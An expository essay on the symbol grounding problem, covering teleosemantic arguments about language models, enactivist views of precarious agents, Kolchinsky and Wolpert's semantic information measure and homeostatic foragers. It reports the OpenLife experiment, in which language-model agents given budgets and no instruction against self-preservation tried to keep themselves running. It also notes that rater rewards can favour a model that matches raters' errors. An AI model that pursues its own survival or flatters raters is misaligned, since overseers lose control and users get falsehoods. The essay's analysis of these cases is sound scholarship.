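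He mentions three responses to the easy problem. Classical AI accepts any method that works. Steels says his robots have solved it. Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues reply that such robots have no desires and no precarious life of their own, so they are not organised in the right way.

Müller also lists several tasks that people call "grounding". One is to produce meaning in a system that has no goals, which is what Taddeo and Floridi require. Another is to find settings that link words to kinds of object, which fairly describes much of Steels's work. Müller thinks neither can succeed as a solution. He is more hopeful about explaining how a species could develop meaning, and about using a computer with sensors and motors to build a system that has meaning, but he leaves both to scientists.

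Goal-relevant categories belong to the easy problem. The position of a forager's boundary, such as 0.6, is not evidence for or against the forager experiencing anything.

The objection about designers also looks weaker once the two problems are separated. If the agent lacks experience, the origin of its goals does not matter, since an agent that gave itself goals could lack experience too. If it lacks a function, the question is what goals do within the agent, and it is not obvious why a designer could not supply something that does the same. Di Paolo and colleagues think the relevant function depends on the agent's having a life to lose, which is a possible answer.

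### Rewards for true answers

Large language models raise the same issue on a larger scale. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. Their designers then usually train them further by reward. In one common method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred ones more likely. The designers choose what to reward, so if that choice were enough to rule out grounding, these models would clearly be ungrounded.

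In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version 2026), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the models can pass. They are concerned with "referential" grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) contrasts this with "relational" grounding, which is about how representations relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions, drawn from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and training or evolution must have selected the state because it carries that information.

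Text satisfies the first condition indirectly, since people write about a world they perceive and act in. One sign of this is that models' representations of colour words partly match the way people see colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* cites work that found this match in models trained on text, using the same L\*a\*b\* space in which Steels and Belpaeme's agents perceived their chips. The models' link to colours passes through other people, as does most people's knowledge of quarks and ancient cities.

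Reward is supposed to satisfy the second condition. If raters prefer accurate answers, training preserves the internal states that help the model answer accurately. Those states then have the function of tracking facts, and the model misrepresents something when they fail to do so. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the models understand anything or have minds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, developed internal states that record whether each square is empty, held by the player about to move or held by the opponent. When researchers altered one of these states as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions changed to fit the new position. It apparently learned to track the board because this helped it predict legal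 moves. Most text doesn't follow such strict rules, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect similar results only in some areas.

Training by reward seems to supply a standard beyond plausible text, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they judge 1,000 answers about mushrooms and are mistaken in 50 cases. They would approve 950 answers from a model that was always correct and all 1,000 from a model that always matched their opinions. The reward would favour the second model because of the 50 cases the raters got wrong. In the other 950 cases the two models would do equally well, just as "edible" and "black-spotted" picked out the same mushrooms for the foragers.

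Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters meant to reward accuracy. But selection depends on the rewards people actually give, just as the programmer's idea of a mushroom made no difference to the foragers. A reward from a physical test, or from running a program the model wrote, would avoid this difficulty.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, finds teleosemantics convincing for frogs because a frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry. A language model, however, is trained to produce good language, and the people who judge that language connect it to the world. Cojocariu thinks grounding begins before words, in an organism's encounters with things that matter to it. A cat tracks a mouse without language, and a child knows cats before she learns what to call them. On this view, no question-and-answer test could tell a grounded speaker from one that had only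 mastered the language.

The contrast with the frog is real, and it shows that any function created by the raters' selection may concern their approval more directly than it concerns cats. It doesn't rule out such a function. Cojocariu also claims that grounding needs an organism's own experience and concerns, but this goes beyond teleosemantics, and a supporter of that theory has no reason to accept it.

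Another critic, Wojciech Kryszak, wrote in a comment on a summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière that people also tune the controllers that regulate machinery, and judge whether those controllers work. If a language model's states have content because training selected them for guiding successful behaviour, the states of such a controller might have content too. Supporters of the theory could accept this, since they separate having content from having a mind. It would be a serious problem only for someone who expected "grounded" to mean much more than having content.

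They also suggest that a model's categories may not match human ones. Training might lead it to track features that matter for prediction or reward but have no human name, like the robot's two kinds of ground. The model could then use human words while the states behind them were about something other than what people mean by those words.

### Text that people have already grounded

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that these models bypass the grounding problem without solving it. The argument is similar in structure to the Z condition, which Floridi helped to formulate twenty years earlier. People connected their words to the world through perception, action and a shared practice of giving reasons, and the models learned from what people wrote. A model that produces the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has learned that people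 say this, and a human reader supplies the connection to Paris.

The paper compares two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, a well-informed person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. For a question *h*, the model's answer is sound if

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

which means that every claim in the model's answer is also among those that the person could have drawn from the texts. Suppose that reliable books support only the claim that a certain mushroom is edible after cooking. If the model answers that it is edible after cooking and grows on oak, the answer is unsound, even if the mushroom does grow on oak. The paper counts such unsupported claims as hallucinations, whether or not they are true.

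The formula therefore measures to what extent human sources support a model's claims, not whether the model's states are about mushrooms. A model whose states tracked mushrooms could still fail by making an unsupported guess, and a model could pass by copying a book. The case against grounding rests on a different part of the framework, in which an arrow representing experience runs from people to the world but is missing from the model's route.

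Floridi and colleagues accept that some of a model's states may track features of the world, but call this tracking parasitic on the people who wrote the text. They reject the argument from reward for a related reason. Negative feedback changes a model's parameters, but the model does not understand the feedback as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and is not responsible for what it produces.

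This criticism only partly applies to the simulated foragers. They did not learn from human text or take their categories from anyone's language, and the 1998 foragers developed their own calls, though their world was much simpler than the one people write about. The argument about borrowed text is therefore separate from the argument about designers' goals, and either could apply to an artificial agent without the other.

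Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that adding images or a body to a language model does not automatically ground it. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network that learned to predict these recordings would link its words to sights and movements in great detail, but it would still be learning from other people's contact with the world. They see more promise in recent robots whose training combines perception, action and success, since some of these robots' states persist because they help the robots act in ways that achieve a particular result.

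Floridi and colleagues also doubt that robots can ground symbols. They say that a camera delivers digital representations, which a robot processes without the experience that people have. But an eye also delivers signals that the brain has to process. If the difference is that a person experiences what the signals convey, the objection depends on Müller's hard problem, and it applies equally to a robot that sets all its own goals.

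## Agents that must keep themselves running

A frog that catches no flies eventually dies, but Cangelosi and Parisi's foragers all lived equally long whatever they ate. Their energy affected only whether they left offspring. Enactivists, who hold that meaning arises from what an organism does to sustain itself, consider this difference decisive because they don't regard a score as a need.

### A score and a need

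In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) asks what could make a robot's engagement with the world meaningful, and looks for the answer in a continuity between life and mind. On the enactive view, food matters to an organism because the organism will cease to exist without it, whereas the points an artificial agent earns matter to the person who keeps the score.

*Self-maintenance* is the activity of a system that maintains the conditions it needs to exist. A system is *precarious* if it would fall apart without that activity. A bacterium in a sugar gradient, for example, swims towards the higher concentration. It uses the sugar to power its swimming and to replace worn-out parts, including the ones that sense sugar. If it swims the wrong way for too long, all of these processes stop.

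A programmer could make a simulated forager "die" by adding a rule that deletes it when its energy falls below zero. The programmer could just as easily change the rule to delete it when its energy rises above 100, and the forager's network would work exactly as before. Nobody could make the same change to a bacterium, because its death is the failure of the processes that make it up, not the result of a separate rule.

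Simulated things, like living ones, can be precarious in some respects. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, analyse precariousness with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A "glider" is a small pattern that keeps re-forming one cell further along. One extra cell in the wrong place can destroy it, although the program has no explicit rule about gliders or their destruction. Beer and Di Paolo use the glider to illustrate three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. But a glider does nothing to avoid danger, so precariousness alone seems insufficient for meaning.

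*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots. An agent that drifts towards a terminal state unless it acts has a reason to treat some events as good or bad and some as more urgent than others. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also argues that an agent needs some way to rank what it perceives, but treats survival as just a difficult, long-lasting goal, so a complex enough goal in a digital world could replace it.

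Enactivists can reply that someone who loses a game of chess can play again, whereas starvation ends the pursuit of every goal. This difference explains why survival usually takes priority, but it doesn't explain why other goals couldn't support meaning. For example, people can use the word "checkmate" correctly or incorrectly, even though nobody's life depends on it.

### Scrambling what an agent knows

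Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turn the idea that meaning depends on survival into a measure. They want it to apply to any physical system, including a newly designed organism with no evolutionary history, which teleosemantics could not cover. The measure works as follows:

1. Choose a system, its environment and a period of time.
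2. Calculate how many bits of information the system's state carries about the environment at the start.
3. Choose a *viability function*, which measures how well the system has kept itself in existence by the end.
4. Scramble all the information, so that the system's state no longer matches its surroundings, and see how far viability changes.
5. Scramble only parts of the information, and find the smallest amount that must remain for viability to stay the same. This amount is the system's *semantic information*.

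Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how many of them crumble within a year, so rocks have almost no semantic information. Hurricanes also have little, because a hurricane will last about as long over one stretch of warm ocean as over another. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter may starve if someone moves it to a different forest, where its memories of the hiding places are useless. A hurricane is at least as precarious as a bird, so the measure requires more than precariousness. The system must also depend on information about its surroundings.

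Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy as the viability function. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is very unlikely to be alive. They also allow a simpler choice, the probability that the system is in a state where it can still maintain itself. For a forager, this is roughly its chance of being alive.

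Suppose a wood contains four equally common kinds of mushroom: yellow round, yellow pointed, red round and red pointed. The yellow ones are edible and the red ones are poisonous. A forager registers both colour and shape, and eats only yellow mushrooms. It will certainly survive the day if it eats an edible mushroom, certainly die if it eats a poisonous one, and have an 80 per cent chance of surviving if it eats nothing.

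| Information left intact | Bits | Chance of surviving the day |
|---|---|---|
| Hue and shape | 2 | 90% |
| Hue only | 1 | 90% |
| Shape only | 1 | 65% |
| None | 0 | 65% |

When the information about hue is scrambled, the forager still registers yellow half the time, whatever mushroom is in front of it. It therefore eats an edible mushroom a quarter of the time and a poisonous one a quarter of the time, and otherwise goes hungry. Scrambling the information about shape makes no difference. Of the forager's two bits of information about the mushroom, only the one about hue is semantic.

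The measure can also separate information about a cue from information about what the cue predicts. Suppose now that one yellow mushroom in ten is poisonous and one red one in ten is edible. The forager's internal state still carries one bit about hue, but only 0.53 bits about edibility. If internal states were shuffled among the foragers facing edible mushrooms, and separately among those facing poisonous ones, some foragers would register the wrong hue, but as many as before would eat each kind. Survival would stay the same, so only the 0.53 bits about edibility count as semantic.

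This result favours "edible" over "yellow", as Millikan's theory does, but only because the two properties do not always occur together. If they did, the measure could not distinguish between them, just as the payoffs could not distinguish between "edible" and "black-spotted".

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of an agent in the middle of a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits. But it can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle locations, so the differences between those three don't affect its survival. It needs to distinguish only "left end", "near me" and "right end", which takes 1.37 bits. These categories form a goal-relevant partition that can be derived from the measure without anyone listing the best actions.

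*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulated foragers as their sensors became less reliable. Viability hardly changed at first, but once reliability fell below a threshold, each further loss of information shortened the foragers' lives.

The measure has two weaknesses as an account of meaning. First, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, the scientist still chooses the viability function. They reply that, unlike a score, this function applies to every physical system, and that almost any other goal requires an agent to keep existing. Second, they define the content of a state as a set of probabilities, so a forager that registers yellow has the content "90 per cent likely to be edible", which is not false when the mushroom turns out to be poisonous. The measure identifies which information matters to an agent, but it does not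 by itself meet Müller's requirement that an agent be able to use a symbol wrongly.

### A classifier that changes its own learning rate

Homeostasis is the regulation of an organism's internal state within limits compatible with life. In 2019, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines that regulate themselves in a similar way. Such a machine could have something like feelings, which would motivate it, help it evaluate its actions, and perhaps help it adapt to a changing world.

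Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested part of this proposal with a network that classifies handwritten digits. They object that earlier "homeostatic" systems merely had instructions to keep some arbitrary number within a range. In their design, digits from 0 to 4 lower the network's learning rate and digits from 5 to 9 raise it. This rate determines how much the network changes after each example. They compare this to someone who has to tell coffee from beer while drinking one or the other to stay suitably alert.

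About once every 100 images, the network can "ingest" the digit it has just classified, which changes its learning rate. It first simulates learning from its recent images at the current rate and at the changed rate, then compares how accurately the two versions classify those images. It ingests the digit if the changed rate gives better results.

The experimenters made the task harder by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that images of 0 might be labelled "nine" and images of 9 "zero". Without swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data (one every 100 images), the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network continued to improve. When stable periods alternated with periods of frequent swaps, the self-regulating network raised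 its learning rate during the swaps but did not lower it again afterwards.

The results show that a network can benefit from regulating its own learning rate, but they are weak evidence that need gives categories meaning. The network learned its ten categories from labels supplied by a teacher. Its "need" added only the division between digits that raise the rate and digits that lower it, and the designers chose that too. Man and colleagues also did not compare the network with standard methods for adjusting learning rates.

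The network is less vulnerable than its description suggests. In the published pseudocode, the effect of a digit depends on the label the network predicts, not on the correct one. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8 and ingests it, its learning rate rises as if the digit were an 8. A frog that mistakes a pellet for a fly doesn't get the nutrition of a fly. The network also can't die. If its learning rate fell to zero, it would stop learning, but it could still classify digits and could later ingest one that raised the rate again.

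### Energy, health and money

In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) studied agents foraging on a 7-by-7 grid with three sources of food and three threats. Eating restores an agent's energy, threats drain it, and the episode ends if it runs out. Hayes trained classifiers to identify an agent's situation from its network's activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.98 for whether the agent was standing on food, 0.95 for whether its energy was low, and 0.85 for whether it faced a threat.

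The agents' internal activity therefore distinguished situations that required different actions. But it did not form compact clusters, and Hayes describes it as graded control rather than a set of discrete categories. The importance of energy is also uncertain. Disabling the sensor for contact with food reduced the success rate by 37 percentage points, whereas hiding the agents' energy level affected the classifiers' predictions more than the agents' behaviour. The agents also received rewards for eating, so the experiment does not show what they would have learned from the need for energy alone.

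An agent with several needs also has to decide which is most urgent. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026), foragers could die of hunger or thirst, and food sometimes turned to poison as they stepped onto it. At one rate of change, 56 per cent of agents that prioritised their most urgent need survived, compared with 22 per cent of agents that weighted their needs equally. When food turned to poison more often, 27 and 14 per cent survived, respectively. The agents had no warning that food was about to change, so the experiment tested how they ranked their needs more than how they categorised food.

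Needs can also give agents something to communicate about. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), each agent has an energy level that falls steadily unless it eats, and an outward expression that shows this level. An agent can learn how its own expressions correspond to its own energy, then use this to infer its partner's energy from the partner's expressions. The expressions therefore signal a condition that the receiver must also regulate in itself. But the energy level and the expressions vary continuously, so the agents don't need to divide them into named categories.

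In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), two agents formed and named categories of emotion based on images, sounds and simulated bodily signals. A naming game made the two agents' categories more similar, even when their bodies reacted differently. However, the bodily signals worked like another sense. The agents did not have to keep them within any limits, and a racing simulated heart had no consequences for an agent.

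Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, review several systems that connect words with needs. In one, by Fujita and colleagues, a robot associated object names with the changes it expected the objects to cause in its internal variables. A simulated robot by Markelius and colleagues had hunger, thirst and curiosity, and learned two-syllable words through a caregiver's responses, but it could keep running even when its needs went unmet. In *alem*, a 2026 system by Tessera and colleagues, some agents with health, food and drink levels learn their own signals. An agent that runs out of health can do nothing until another revives it.

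Chen and Chen's agent starts with 350 units of health, which can only fall. In each encounter, a partner makes a polite or a businesslike request. The agent can answer or refuse, and can appeal for protection or offer help in exchange for it. Protection prevents most of the damage from that encounter. In one population, partners tend to protect an agent that answers a polite request with an appeal and a businesslike one with an offer of exchange. In another, this pairing is reversed. The agent learns which reply is likely to work and chooses the one that should keep it alive longest.

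The agent's choices depended on both its health and its past encounters. This comes close to a goal-relevant category of speech, because whether a request is polite or businesslike matters to the agent only through what it predicts about protection. But a pretrained language model had already encoded the style of each request as a point in a space, so the agent did not have to discover the difference itself. Its designers also gave it an exact model of how damage affects its health. Chen and Chen count the agent as precarious because its actions affect how long it can continue, which in turn affects what it does. An enactivist could object that its death is still only an event defined in a program.

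*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) used real money instead of simulated health. It gave six language-model agents internet access and a limited budget. Every call to a model cost money, and an agent that ran out was counted as dead. No agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying a basic income of $15 a day. After 85 days, one agent sold a book of its essays for $5.

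The agents' dependence on money was real, since somebody has to pay for the computers. But the researchers could keep the agents running whatever the agents did. They had also removed an instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life, so the agents' efforts to survive may partly reflect what they had read. The agents' words came from human text, so the experiment can't show whether the need for money would have led them to develop any.

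### Plants, single cells and small vocabularies

Müller holds that plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics. They also have to keep themselves alive, so on his view self-maintenance can't be enough for meaning. He gives these examples without arguing for them, and an enactivist could reply that sugar already has significance for a bacterium. The disagreement is partly about how broadly to use the word "meaning".

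Even if sugar is significant to a bacterium, the bacterium has no *symbol* for sugar, that is, no name it could use when sugar is absent or combine with other names. Self-maintenance could at most explain why some outcomes count as success or failure for the bacterium itself rather than for an observer. It would not explain how names develop or how agents come to share them.

Another objection is that survival may require too few distinctions to support a vocabulary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's agent needed only three categories for its five locations, and the forager in the wood needed only two for four kinds of mushroom. Combining categories can produce new ones, but it can't separate things that belong to exactly the same original categories.

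The number of distinctions that matter for survival depends on the period considered, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest could range from a tenth of a second to a century for people. The shape of a mushroom might not affect whether a forager survives today, but it could indicate where more will grow next month. People also depend on one another, so a distinction that matters to a neighbour can come to matter to them, much as the style of a request does for Chen and Chen's agent. With enough such connections, survival might support a large vocabulary, although some words would be only very remotely related to staying alive.

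Artificial agents face a further difficulty because their needs differ from those of animals. A robot that runs on electricity has reason to distinguish working sockets from dead ones, but it doesn't need to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones to survive. Its designer could let it recharge only after it sorts mushrooms correctly, but that link between mushrooms and survival would be as arbitrary as the points in a game.
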